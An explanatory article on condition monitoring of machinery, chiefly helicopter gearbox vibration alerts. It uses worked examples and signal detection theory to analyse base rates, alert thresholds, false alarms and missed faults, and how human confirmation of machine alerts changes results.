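# Machine alerts and human confirmation in safety-critical monitoring: how the division of work changes false alarms and missed failures

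## From sensor reading to maintenance decision

Condition monitoring means measuring a machine while it runs to find a developing fault before the machine fails. Helicopters carry vibration sensors on their gearboxes, pipelines have pressure and flow meters along their length, and railways place heat detectors beside the track to catch overheating axle bearings. Software compares the readings with a limit and raises an alert, a signal that an item may be faulty and needs checking. In refineries and power stations, an alert is usually called an "alarm". In most of these settings, a person must then confirm the alert, which means deciding whether it justifies action.

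A maintenance decision can go wrong through a false alarm, where staff ground an aircraft or strip a pump that has nothing wrong with it, or a missed fault, where nobody acts in time on a real defect. People usually hope that human confirmation will remove false alarms without adding many missed faults. Whether it does depends on easily overlooked details of the workflow, starting with what the person sees.

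### One alert, step by step

Monitoring a helicopter gearbox bearing whose surface has begun to pit relies on the premise that a degraded condition comes before the failure, grows as the machine runs, and at some point becomes detectable. This premise appears in EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), the European aviation regulator's specification for large helicopters. *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018), the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance for operators of such systems, sets out the steps from there.

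A sensor measures vibration in flight. Because the bearing is an internal part, its signal reaches the sensor mixed with signals from other parts. The signal also varies with the gearbox casing and with recent maintenance. Software filters the signal to a band of frequencies and traces the outline of its peaks, called the envelope, where the regular knocks of a damaged bearing stand out. It then uses the envelope to compute a condition indicator, a single number that should rise as the bearing deteriorates.

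The software then compares the indicator with a threshold, which can be a fixed vibration level, a level based on experience with the whole fleet, or one learnt from the individual helicopter. A healthy gearbox that has always run rough may keep crossing a fleet-wide threshold. If a helicopter already has a fault when the learning begins, its individual threshold may be set too high to detect that fault.

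If the indicator is over the threshold, maintenance staff get an alert. Guidance differs on what the alert means. The 2018 guidance says it tells staff of "the need to review data", while the CAA's *AMC1 SPA.HOFO.155 Vibration health monitoring (VHM) system* refers to "the need to intervene". Engineers who treat an alert as a reason to review data may well dismiss more alerts than those who think they need to intervene.

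The reviewer looks at the indicator's recent history, at secondary indicators that are too unreliable to trigger alerts, and at the same readings from other aircraft. They may dismiss the alert, put the bearing under closer watch for a few flights, or send a mechanic to inspect it. If the inspection supports the alert, the operator removes the part and sends it to a workshop, which opens and tests it. The CAA wants the operator to report the removed part, the workshop's finding and the vibration data to the organisation that holds the design approval, which compares the defect with the assumptions behind the system. The CAA added a process for this in 2012, after a recommendation from air accident investigators.

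### The four outcomes and the base rate

Every monitored item either has a fault or does not, and either triggers an alert or does not. The figures below are for an invented set of 10,000 bearing checks in which 20 bearings are faulty.

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 (hits) | 200 (false alarms) |
| No alert | 2 (missed faults) | 9,780 (correctly left alone) |

The hit rate is the share of real faults that trigger an alert, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy items that do so, here 200 out of 9,980, or 2%. Both describe the detector at its present threshold, and both look respectable. Yet a mechanic who opens all 218 flagged bearings will find a fault in only one of every twelve. That proportion is the predictive value, and it depends on a third quantity, the base rate, which is the share of monitored items that really have a fault:

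predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

At the table's base rate of 0.2%, about 8% of alerts indicate real faults. With the same sensor and threshold, that share rises to 48% if the base rate is 2%. So when an engineer complains that most alerts are false, the fault may be rare rather than the detector poor.

The base rate also changes over time, sometimes because the monitoring worked. In the 2025 paper *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice describe alerts for a cooling-air valve on the 737 MAX whose actuator seal tended to tear. The supplier modified the valve, and failures dropped sharply. Boeing has since been suppressing the alerts for airlines that report having made the change. With few torn seals left to find, an unchanged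 alert would have produced mostly false alarms.

Operators often measure something other than these rates, which makes published figures hard to compare. The CAA calls an alert an "alarm" only if it turns out to require maintenance, a "false alert" if review clears it, and a "false alarm" if it leads to unnecessary work. Its target of at most one alert leading to maintenance action per 50 flight hours measures workload, since it does not separate justified from unnecessary work. The CAA also recommends that no more than 5% of alerts become alarms. Taken literally, this would limit correct alerts as well as mistaken ones, so the CAA probably meant false alarms.

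### Four ways of dividing the work

The gearbox example is a case of serial confirmation, in which the person sees only what the machine has flagged and can pass it or dismiss it. The helicopter engineer could in principle also browse the unflagged data, but the CAA gives the volume of data and the shortage of time as the reasons for automatic alerting. So the reviewer can remove false alarms and can wrongly dismiss real faults, but is unlikely to find a fault that never triggered an alert.

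A person and a machine can instead judge every item separately. Suppose a factory X-rays the welds on its pressure vessels, and an inspector reads each image before seeing the software's result. The inspector can then catch a crack that the software missed, but has to read every image, and the factory needs a rule for disagreements. If it repairs a weld when either of them objects, it will miss fewer cracks but repair more sound welds than if it requires both to object.

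Two-threshold routing saves labour by sending people only the doubtful cases. A camera system on a casting line might give each part a defect score. The line would pass parts scoring below 0.2, scrap those above 0.9 and send the rest to an inspector. But nobody would inspect a cracked casting that scored 0.1, so the scheme's safety depends on how reliable the software's confident judgements are.

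A machine can also act by itself, subject to a human veto. For example, a compressor's controller might begin a shutdown when vibration stays above a limit, and give the operator thirty seconds to cancel it. This differs from serial confirmation when the person does nothing. If the operator is busy or away, the compressor stops, whereas a helicopter with an unread gearbox alert keeps flying unless some rule grounds it. A veto system therefore protects against inattention, but it can also lead to shutdowns that an attentive person would have prevented.

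### Days to review, or seconds

A pitted bearing usually leaves the reviewer time to wait for the next flight's data, ask the manufacturer, or have someone inspect the gearbox, and each of these adds evidence that the original alert did not contain. Operators can also sort alerts by urgency. *EASA & FAA HUMS / VHM Developments*, a summary by the consultancy Aerossurance, describes the scheme that EASA proposed in late 2014 for helicopter health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS): red for action before the next flight, amber for conditions that maintenance staff should know about but that do not ground the aircraft, and a further colour for matters that may affect later maintenance.

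The time available depends on the part. The CAA allows at most 25 hours without a successful download and assessment of the main indicators, and at most 10 hours for a part under close monitoring. It also warns that some fatigue failures become detectable only a few hours ahead. The whole warning period can then fall between two downloads, in which case even a skilled reviewer cannot catch the failure in time. Accident investigators have recommended that operators be required to analyse vibration data in near real time, and EASA lists this recommendation among the safety issues behind a revision of its rules. The same problem arises with less dangerous faults. Sindewald and colleagues recount that Boeing's first alert for the 737 MAX valve used full-flight recordings, which took one or two days to arrive and process, so the company built a second version that runs on the aircraft.

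A controller who gets a low-pressure alarm on a gas pipeline may have a few minutes to respond, or less. The controller can check the alarm mostly against the same instruments that fed it, and if the pipe has ruptured, gas is escaping the whole time. Confirmation here means choosing between shutting down and waiting. A wrong shutdown is expensive, so the controller cannot treat every alarm as real.

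*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a multidisciplinary framework for human oversight, divides the human task into parts that help to locate the difference. The relevant information has to reach the person, who must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and means to intervene in time. An organisation with days to respond can fix a weakness in any of these by bringing in a colleague or taking another measurement, but when there are only seconds, the person has only what the interface and training have already supplied.

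An alert that is good enough for maintenance may therefore be unfit for decisions in flight. A predictive value of 8% makes an alert a fair reason to inspect a gearbox in a hangar but a poor reason to land a helicopter in the sea. The CAA advises against streaming vibration data to the ground so that engineers can guide a crew in flight, because the systems are not reliable enough and the practice could add to the risk.

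### How anyone learns whether an alert was right

The table above can show all four outcomes because its numbers are invented. A real operator opens the 218 flagged bearings, finds 18 faults and 200 healthy parts, and leaves the other 9,782 in service unopened. The two missed faults enter the records only if those bearings later fail or someone finds the faults during other work.

Records of opened parts give a predictive value but almost no information about missed faults, which is a serious gap. Suppose that 60 bearings had been faulty rather than 20, and that the detector had still flagged 18. The hit rate would be 30% instead of 90%, but the workshop's records would look almost the same. Human review widens the gap because a dismissed alert usually leads to no removal either, so a real fault that the reviewer dismissed is recorded as a false alert.

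An operator could open a random sample of unflagged parts, but for rare faults the sample has to be very large. With two faulty bearings among 9,782, opening 200 would find a fault about one time in twenty-five. The CAA asks designers to use seeded defects, damage that engineers introduce deliberately and then try to detect. The engineers know which parts are damaged, but an artificial notch may not vibrate like natural wear, and the experimenters have chosen the base rate. Failures in service are another source of evidence. A review in the mid-1990s, which the CAA still uses as its minimum standard, concluded that helicopter systems detected about 70% of the failure modes that occurred on the components they monitored.

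Because of these difficulties, some companies grade alerts by what users do with them. Sindewald and colleagues propose treating alerts that airlines mostly accept and complete as good performers, and those that airlines reject or leave to expire as poor ones. They recommend calculating precision and recall (other names for predictive value and hit rate) only for the worst alerts, because data on removals and logbook entries are hard to obtain. This is a sensible way to limit the work when a catalogue contains thousands of alerts. As evidence about human confirmation, however, it is circular, because it judges the machine by the reviewer's verdict. An alert that airlines readily accept but that misses half the faults would not be examined more closely.

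Even opening up a part does not settle whether the warning was right. Workshops record "no fault found" when they discover no defect in a removed part, but the literature review *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) gives many reasons to doubt this verdict. Most of its cases concern electronics. A loose connection or a poor solder joint may fail only under conditions that the test bench does not reproduce. Crews in a hurry may replace three units when only one is faulty, which clears the problem but later leads to two no-fault-found verdicts, although the original warning was right. Cranfield University's *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* applies the four outcomes to the workshop's own verdicts. A no-fault-found verdict on a faulty unit is a missed fault, and the unit goes back into service.

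This makes old statistics hard to interpret. In a 1992 British Airways audit, which Khan and colleagues cite, 14% of removed components overall and 30% of certain avionics had no fault found. No one knows how many of those components were healthy. One civil aviation procedure in the same review uses the aircraft for the test instead of the bench. The engineer replaces the suspect unit with one known to work. If the fault comes back on the next flight or soon after, the removed unit was probably fine and returns to stock. If the fault stays away, the removed unit goes to the workshop as possibly faulty.

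If staff replace a bearing early and the workshop finds light pitting, the alert correctly indicated damage. But nobody can find out whether the bearing would have failed in 20 hours or lasted until its next overhaul, because it is no longer in service. EASA raises a related problem for manufacturers that want to use monitoring to extend replacement intervals: service records from parts replaced at the old interval may understate the risk of running them for longer.

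### Better than what?

A claim that human confirmation improves monitoring needs a comparison. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a person who takes over when the system fails, a person who catches its errors, and a combination that performs better than either person or system alone. The last is the most demanding standard and requires comparing the combination with at least the system alone and the person alone. Monitoring by an unaided person is mostly hypothetical for a large helicopter fleet, since nobody could read all the data, but in weld inspection it is the current practice that software would replace.

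The reviewer's results should also be compared with those of the machine alone at a higher threshold. Suppose that, of the 218 alerts, a reviewer correctly dismisses 150 of the 200 false ones and wrongly dismisses 3 of the 18 real ones, leaving 15 faults caught and 50 false alarms. The operator could also have reduced the false alarms to 50 by raising the machine's threshold. If the indicator's values for healthy and faulty bearings follow two bell curves of equal width, the machine alone would then catch between 15 and 16 of the 20 faults, so the review would have gained nothing. If the reviewer had wrongly dismissed only one real alert, 17 faults would have been caught, and the machine alone would have produced about 107 false alarms to catch as many.

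## Choosing the alert threshold

The comparison between a reviewer and a higher threshold assumed that readings from healthy and faulty bearings follow two bell curves. This model comes from signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing yes-or-no decisions about noisy measurements. An engineer can use it to estimate how many faults the machine will miss for a given cut in false alarms, and where to set the threshold if someone can estimate the harm from each kind of error.

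### Two overlapping curves

Readings from healthy bearings vary because gearboxes, sensors and flights differ. A chart of how often each reading occurs shows a bell curve centred on the healthy mean. Readings from faulty bearings are higher on average and form a second curve further to the right. The curves overlap because some healthy bearings read higher than some faulty ones, so no threshold can separate the two groups completely. The share of the healthy curve above the threshold is the false-alarm rate, and the share of the faulty curve above it is the hit rate.

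Engineers call the distance between the two means d′ ("d prime") and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. A larger d′ means less overlap. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate it from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. The bearing detector in the earlier table, with rates of 90% and 2%, has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.05, or about 3.3.

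Moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but not d′. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. A worthless detector flags healthy and faulty items equally often, so its ROC curve is a straight diagonal. A good detector's curve bends towards the corner where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. Adjusting the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve, so an operator who wants a better curve needs a better sensor, better processing or more readings.

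### The cost rule

The height of the faulty curve divided by the height of the healthy curve, measured at the threshold, is the likelihood ratio β. Where the curves cross, β is 1. Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold very slightly. The machine then catches a few more faults and raises a few more false alarms. The threshold is in the best place when the cost of those extra false alarms exactly equals the saving from the extra faults, which gives the rule that Meyer and Kuchar state:

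β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault]

β* is the likelihood ratio at the best threshold, and p is the base rate. The cost of a false alarm means the extra cost compared with leaving a healthy item alone. The cost of a missed fault means the extra cost compared with catching it, so a repair that the operator must pay for either way does not count. For two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold lies d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′ standard deviations above the healthy mean.

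This example uses 10,000 component checks with 20 real faults and a d′ of 3. The table shows the average results at three thresholds when the machine works alone.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the healthy mean | Faults found | False alarms | Predictive value | Best if a missed fault costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (midway between the curves) | 18.7 | 667 | 3% | about 500 times a false alarm |
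| 2.5 | 13.8 | 62 | 18% | about 25 times a false alarm |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 43% | between 5 and 6 times a false alarm |

The last column follows from the rule. At the midpoint β is 1, and (1 − p)/p is 9,980/20, or 499, so the midpoint is best when a missed fault is 499 times as bad as a false alarm. Adding up the harm from both kinds of error confirms this. With a ratio of 500, the midpoint does as much harm as about 1,335 false alarms, made up of 667 actual false alarms and 1.3 missed faults counted as 500 each. At 2.5 standard deviations the total is about 3,150, because the machine misses 6.2 faults.

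At that cost ratio, the midpoint threshold is the cheapest setting available, even though a mechanic using it would open about 37 components for every fault found and would probably call the system useless. A low predictive value therefore does not by itself show that the threshold is badly set.

### Many channels, many readings

A threshold that works for one bearing may be unusable for a whole aircraft. *A Time-Frequency Analysis Based Filtering Policy for False Alarm Removal* (Leoni, Palman and Tanelli) describes monitoring on the AW169 helicopter, where 23 vibration sensors cover 88 transmission components, making 180 sensor-component pairs. The system records data in cycles of about 15 minutes. Suppose each pair had one indicator, checked once per cycle, whose healthy readings followed a bell curve, and the threshold were 3 standard deviations above the healthy mean. A healthy helicopter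 would then produce about one false alert per flying hour. The CAA's target for alerts leading to maintenance action is one per 50 hours. If staff acted on every alert, meeting that target would require a threshold of about 4 standard deviations. At that threshold, a detector with a d′ of 3 would catch a fault in only 15% of readings.

Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, calculates the alert threshold for a proposed data centre in space with 100,000 telemetry channels. Testing each channel once a second means 8.64 billion tests a day. To limit false alerts to one every ten days, the threshold must be about 6.8 standard deviations, or 7.1 if the tests run ten times a second.

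Turyshev notes that such thresholds can make slowly developing faults hard to detect. If noise is independent between readings, a fault that shifts the readings by two standard deviations will take about two weeks on average to cross a threshold of 6.8, and a shift of one standard deviation will take about nine years. The average of 100 readings has a tenth of the noise, so even the one-standard-deviation shift would stand out clearly within two minutes. Turyshev therefore recommends fixed limits only for immediate dangers. For other faults, the design combines evidence over time, across several measurements and across the fleet.

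### Ways to cut false alarms, and what they cost

A persistence rule is the simplest way to gather evidence over time. According to Leoni and colleagues, one of the most widely used rules triggers an alert only when an indicator has crossed its threshold more than a set number of times within a set period. *Flight-State-Driven Threshold Optimization Framework for Rotorcraft HUMS* (2025), a study of in-service helicopter data, describes a system that starts tracking a component after the first crossing and makes a record for maintenance staff only after the second.

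In the 10,000-check example, suppose the machine takes two independent readings of each component and alerts only if both exceed the midpoint threshold. False alarms fall from 667 to about 45, while faults found fall only from 18.7 to 17.4. This is much better than raising the threshold to 2.5 standard deviations, because the second reading adds information. The benefit disappears if both readings have the same error. For example, a gearbox that always runs rough will cross the threshold as easily on the second reading as on the first.

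Requiring persistence also delays the alert, by about 15 minutes if the system repeats its readings in flight or by a whole flight if it takes one reading per flight. If a manufacturer wants monitoring to replace an inspection or lengthen the interval between inspections, EASA normally expects the shortest time between a fault becoming detectable and the part becoming unsafe to be at least three times the longest interval between data reviews. A rule that required crossings at three successive reviews would use up that whole margin.

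Combining indicators adds evidence without delaying the alert. Leoni and colleagues blame many false alarms on systems that give each indicator its own threshold and ignore how the indicators vary together. Meyer and Kuchar cite a formula for the ideal case, in which two independent sources with discriminations d′₁ and d′₂ have a combined discrimination of √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Two independent indicators, each with a d′ of 3, would together reach 4.2. Indicators computed from the same vibration signal share much of their noise, so the real gain is smaller.

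A rule that requires several indicators to agree can miss a fault that shows up in only some of them. In the 2025 helicopter study, the shaft-balance indicator for a misaligned gear peaked at both sensor positions before the repair, while two other indicators for the same gear stayed below their revised thresholds. A rule requiring all three to agree would have missed the misalignment.

Thresholds learned for each aircraft can handle a gearbox that always runs rough, which persistence cannot. One method sets the threshold at the mean of past readings plus a fixed number of standard deviations. *Flight-State-Driven Threshold Optimization Framework for Rotorcraft HUMS* uses five, after discarding extreme spikes that would otherwise inflate the standard deviation and raise the threshold. The paper acknowledges that repeated spikes can be an early sign of trouble, so discarding them risks missing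 a fault. The large margin also delays detection. A fault that raises the indicator by three standard deviations has only about a 2% chance of crossing the threshold at any one reading. The method therefore relies on damage growing well beyond that point before the part fails.

Changes in operating conditions cause another kind of false alarm, because a healthy gearbox vibrates differently at high torque. The CAA suggests collecting data only in particular phases of flight, but a flight that never settles into the right phase then yields no reading. EASA asks manufacturers to consider separate alert criteria for different conditions, but there is then less data for setting each criterion.

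The 2025 study adjusts the threshold for each flight. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many related variables, to describe the usual pattern of 45 measurements, such as rotor speed and oil temperature, across 100 normal flights. If a later flight departs further from this pattern than 97.5% of normal flights do, the software raises the threshold in proportion, by up to half. The share of flights with an alarm outside the known fault periods fell from about 20% under the old thresholds to 3%, although simpler ways of resetting the thresholds also reduced it substantially.

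The adjustment can only raise the threshold, so it could hide a fault. A damaged gear may be easiest to detect under heavy load, when the threshold may be at its highest. A failing part might also heat the oil. The software could then treat the warm oil as an unusual flight condition and raise the threshold for the vibration that the fault is causing.

### Where the assumptions fail

Applying the cost rule requires knowing the shape of the faulty curve, but operators have very few faults to estimate it from. Leoni and colleagues had three to four years of data on two helicopters, with one fault in each, and about 0.01% of the stored vibration recordings related to a fault. For monitoring that replaces or extends inspections, EASA's guideline is two to seven independent tests or service events, depending on how severe the failure is and how hard it is to detect. Even if a detector caught seven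 faults out of seven, its true hit rate could be as low as 65% at the 95% confidence level. EASA therefore also asks for a physical understanding of how the damage grows, and for safety margins.

Some components have too little data even for a provisional threshold. EASA allows a system to be approved without alert criteria for parts where experience has shown that such thresholds do not work, as long as the manufacturer gathers the missing data in service. In the 2025 study, only 10 of 34 transmission indicators had a threshold. An indicator without a threshold cannot trigger an alert, so an absence of false alarms from it would not be evidence of accuracy.

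The curve for a growing fault also shifts over time. As damage spreads in a pitted bearing, its readings rise, so d′ might be 1 this week and 4 next month. For this kind of fault, a higher threshold mostly delays the alert. The fault is missed only if the bearing fails before the alert, or if the alert comes too late for anyone to act.

The healthy curve is easier to measure, but it is often not a bell curve. On a bell curve, a healthy reading exceeds the mean by five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million readings. Some engineers model vibration levels with the Rayleigh distribution, which has a longer upper tail. Under that distribution, a healthy reading goes that high about once in 28,000 readings, so a threshold set there would produce more than a hundred times as many false alarms as a designer who assumed a bell curve would expect. Turyshev's threshold of 6.8 standard deviations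 is even more sensitive to this error, because it relies on the shape of the curve at odds of about one in 86 billion.

People also disagree about costs. The operator pays for each needless inspection, while the passengers bear much of the harm from a missed gearbox fault. The cost of a miss also depends on other safeguards, such as a detector for metal chips in the oil that might find the same damage. The best threshold changes only with the logarithm of the cost ratio. In the 10,000-check example, if a missed fault is 50 times as costly as a false alarm instead of 500 times, the best threshold rises from 1.5 to just under 2.3 standard deviations. But that rise reduces false alarms from 667 to about 117 and faults found from 18.7 to 15.4, so a dispute about costs is still worth settling.

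Even a well-chosen threshold can go out of date when maintenance raises or lowers a healthy gearbox's readings. Higher readings can cause false alarms, while lower readings can let a fault grow further before it triggers an alert. Industry guidance cited in the 2025 study recommends a review at least every two years or 500 flight hours. For newly approved systems, EASA recommends an in-service trial covering at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. It also wants manufacturers to investigate damaged parts that the monitoring should have detected but staff found by other means. These investigations are one of the few routine sources of evidence about missed faults.

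Changes in vibration after maintenance also make it harder to judge past alerts. The 2025 study counted an alarm as genuine if staff replaced the component and the alarm then stopped. But taking a gearbox apart and reassembling it can change its vibration even when the old part was sound, so some alarms counted as genuine in such a dataset may have been false.

### When a person will check the alert

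The calculations so far assume that every alert leads straight to action. Under serial confirmation, a false alert may take only an hour of an engineer's time, while the engineer never sees a fault that falls below the threshold. For both reasons, the best threshold is usually lower than it would be if the machine acted alone.

Suppose that each review costs r, and that the reviewer sends a share h of the real alerts and a share f of the false ones on for action. If these shares stay the same when the threshold moves, the rule becomes:

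β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(r + f × cost of a false alarm) / (h × cost of a missed fault − r)]

If a missed fault is as bad as 25 false alarms, the best threshold for the machine alone is 2.5 standard deviations. Adding a reviewer who passes 90% of real alerts and 20% of false ones lowers the best threshold to about 2.1, assuming a review is a twentieth as bad as a false alarm. The machine then flags about 190 healthy components instead of 62, and 16.5 faulty ones instead of 13.8. If the reviewer passes almost everything, there is no reason to lower the threshold, because the operator has the extra work of reviews and still opens nearly all the healthy components the machine flags.

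In practice the reviewer's shares will change, because a lower threshold makes each alert weaker evidence of a fault, and the reviewer should then require stronger evidence before confirming it. Meyer and Kuchar work through a related case in which a person examines every item and also sees the machine's verdict. Person and machine each have a d′ of 1, faults are as common as healthy items, and a missed fault is twice as bad as a false alarm. Without the machine, the person's threshold should be 0.69 standard deviations below the midpoint between the curves. With the machine, it should fall to 1.32 below the midpoint after an alert and rise to 0.31 above without one. These adjustments depend on the machine's threshold, so Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers have to solve for the machine's and the person's thresholds together.

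One practical answer is to give an indicator two thresholds. The CAA's guidance allows a sensitive one that gives staff advisory information for a preliminary investigation, and another that grounds the helicopter until maintenance has brought the reading down. The CAA expects the grounding threshold to be used only on rotors and external shafts, for which the manufacturer already publishes vibration limits.

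## What a human check adds in theory

Under serial confirmation, the operator acts on a component only if the machine flags it and a person then agrees. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) call this a yes/yes rule in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. At a fixed machine threshold, the person can only remove alerts, so false alarms fall and missed faults stay the same or rise. The machine and person together find more faults only if the operator lowers the machine's threshold, knowing that someone will check the alerts.

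### What the confirmer removes

In the earlier example, 10,000 component checks include 20 real faults, and the machine's d′ is 3. With its threshold midway between the two curves, the machine flags 18.7 faulty components and 667 healthy ones. If a confirmer passes 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones, and makes errors unrelated to the machine's, staff act on 16.8 real faults and 67 false alarms. The check removes 600 false alarms but raises the number of missed faults from 1.3 to 3.2.

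The machine alone could also have kept false alarms to 67 with its threshold raised to 2.47 standard deviations above the healthy mean, but it would then have found 14.0 faults. The confirmer therefore adds 2.8 detected faults and must carry out 685 reviews. To match the machine alone, the confirmer must pass about 75% of the true alerts, since 75% of 18.7 is 14.0. Someone who passes 75% of true alerts and 10% of false ones has a d′ of about 2, so even matching the machine takes considerable skill.

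The value of the check also depends on how much harm a missed fault does. If a missed fault is as bad as 25 false alarms, the machine's errors at its best threshold do as much harm as 216 false alarms. Adding the confirmer and using the midpoint threshold lowers the total to 147, or to 181 if each review counts as a twentieth of a false alarm.

If a missed fault is as bad as 500 false alarms, adding the same confirmer increases the total harm. Measured in false alarms, it rises from 1,335 for the machine alone to 1,668, because the extra missed faults outweigh the false alarms avoided. Lowering the machine's threshold to suit this confirmer brings the total back to about 1,336, but staff must then review more than 2,200 alerts. If a person always dismisses a tenth of the real alerts, the pair can catch at most 18 of 20 faults, however sensitive the machine is.

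### Looking at the same evidence

These figures assume that the reviewer has information the machine does not. Suppose the reviewer sees only the value of the indicator that triggered the alert. Dismissing the lower values then just applies a second, higher threshold to the same number. To cut the false alarms to 67, the reviewer has to set this threshold at 2.47 standard deviations and will find 14.0 faults, the same as the machine would find alone with the same threshold. If the reviewer's standard varies from day to day, the result will be worse than with a fixed threshold.

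Most reviewers fall somewhere between these two cases. Their errors are correlated with the machine's if the healthy components it flags also tend to look faulty to them. A healthy gearbox that always runs rough can mislead both the software and an engineer reading its vibration charts.

Even moderate correlation can remove most of the benefit. Suppose the confirmer would pass 90% of all faulty components and 10% of all healthy ones, but the confirmer's evidence and the machine's have a correlation of 0.5 among components in the same condition. The machine has already selected the healthy components that look most suspicious, so the confirmer now passes 36% of the false alerts, along with 92% of the true ones. Staff act on 17.1 faults and 241 false alarms. A machine alone would find 16.9 faults with the same number of false alarms, so the gain shrinks from 2.8 faults to 0.2. An operator who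 tests confirmers on randomly chosen components will therefore overestimate how well they sort alerts.

If person and machine could combine their full evidence perfectly, their joint d′ would follow from this formula, in which ρ is the correlation:

joint d′² = (d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρ·d′₁·d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)

For two partners with a d′ of 3 each, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers the joint d′ from the earlier 4.2 to 3.5, and identical errors lower it to 3. A weaker partner can stop helping at a lower correlation. For example, a person with a d′ of 1.5 adds nothing to a machine with a d′ of 3 if the correlation is 0.5.

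The evidence a reviewer checks matters as much as the reviewer's skill. Another chart from the same gearbox sensor shares much of the original reading's error, whereas opening the gearbox or checking its oil for metal chips gives evidence that is prone to different errors.

### A person who sees everything

A weld inspector who reads every X-ray image and also sees the software's verdict can dismiss alerts and report defects that the software missed. Robinson and Sorkin described the best strategy for this in 1985, in what researchers call the contingent-criterion model. The inspector uses two cutoffs for reporting a defect, requiring less visible evidence when the software has flagged the weld than when it has not.

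Both cutoffs follow from the machine's hit rate (HR) and false-alarm rate (FAR). An alert multiplies the odds of a fault by HR/FAR, while silence multiplies them by (1 − HR)/(1 − FAR). With the threshold at the midpoint, the machine in the example has rates of 93.3% and 6.7%, so an alert makes the odds 14 times higher and silence makes them 14 times lower. Putting the new odds into the earlier cost rule gives two likelihood ratios:

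β(alert) = β* × FAR / HR

β(silence) = β* × (1 − FAR) / (1 − HR)

Here β* is the best ratio for a person working without the machine. Each cutoff lies ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the midpoint between the person's own two curves, where d′ is the person's discrimination. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, sets out the remaining steps. The joint hit rate is an average over the faults that the machine caught and those it missed:

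joint hit rate = HR × (person's hit rate after an alert) + (1 − HR) × (person's hit rate after silence)

The joint false-alarm rate has the same form, and the joint d′ follows from the two rates in the usual way.

The table compares several rules applied to the same machine and the same independent person, who has a d′ of about 2.6. Harm is measured in false alarms, with one missed fault counting as 500, and doesn't include the person's time. Except in the last two rows, the person objects to 90% of faulty components and 10% of healthy ones.

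| Rule | Faults found | False alarms | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 18.7 | 667 | 1,335 |
| Person alone | 18.0 | 998 | 1,998 |
| Act if both object | 16.8 | 67 | 1,668 |
| Act if either objects | 19.9 | 1,598 | 1,665 |
| Settle disagreements by coin toss | 18.3 | 832 | 1,666 |
| Act if both object, with the person's lenient cutoff | 18.5 | 267 | 1,032 |
| Person sees everything and uses both cutoffs | 19.3 | 364 | 729 |

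The lenient cutoff makes serial confirmation worthwhile at this cost ratio. The person passes 99% of the true alerts and 40% of the false ones. This does far less harm than using a stricter cutoff that rejects 90% of the false alerts, even though it looks like careless reviewing.

With the strict cutoff, the person also finds 0.8 of the 1.3 faults that the machine missed, but raises 97 more false alarms. To find these faults, the person must examine more than 9,300 components that the machine did not flag.

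Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an automatic monitor with partly correlated evidence, as in a cockpit or a power-station control room. Designers usually choose the threshold that is best for the machine alone. They, too, found that this practice does not suit the pair, and that designers could greatly improve joint performance by accounting for the operator's workload.

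### The most a pair can gain

Meyer and Kuchar used the contingent-criterion model to calculate an upper limit on joint performance. For each combination of human and machine d′, they tried many machine thresholds, worked out the person's two best cutoffs for each, and kept the highest joint d′. They then fitted a simple formula to the results:

joint d′ ≈ √(dH² + dA² − 0.3·dH·dA)

In this formula, dH is the person's d′ and dA is the machine's. The last term reflects the information lost when the machine reduces its reading to an alert or silence. The table compares their computed limits with the formula and with the ideal case in which the person receives the machine's full reading.

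| Person's d′ | Machine's d′ | Computed limit | Formula | With the full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | about 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

Partners of equal ability gain the most. If faults are as common as healthy items and both errors are equally serious, a detector with a d′ of 1 is wrong in 31% of cases and one with a d′ of 1.3 in 26%. A much weaker person adds very little to a good machine, even when that person behaves perfectly. When the machine's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, the person lowers the error rate only from 15.9% to 15.1%.

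The calculation assumes that the person and the organisation weigh errors in the same way, and that an error is equally serious whether or not there was an alert. But an engineer who dismissed an alert before a gearbox failed may face more blame than one who never received an alert, and may therefore confirm too readily. The model also treats events as independent over time, which does not fit a crack that grows for weeks. It assumes equal-width bell curves, and that the person's and the machine's errors are independent. Since person and machine often share information, Meyer and Kuchar think their limits are probably too high. They also cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto which suggested that people may discriminate differently after an alert, perhaps because they look more carefully, and this could raise the limits.

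Reaching the limit also requires the person to give the machine's verdict the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar represent trust by the gap between the person's two cutoffs, compared with the best gap. With no gap the person ignores the machine, and with a very large gap the person obeys it. Too much trust in a poor machine can make the pair worse than the person alone, and too little trust in a good machine can make the pair worse than the machine alone. Misplaced trust does much less damage when the person and the machine are about equally good.

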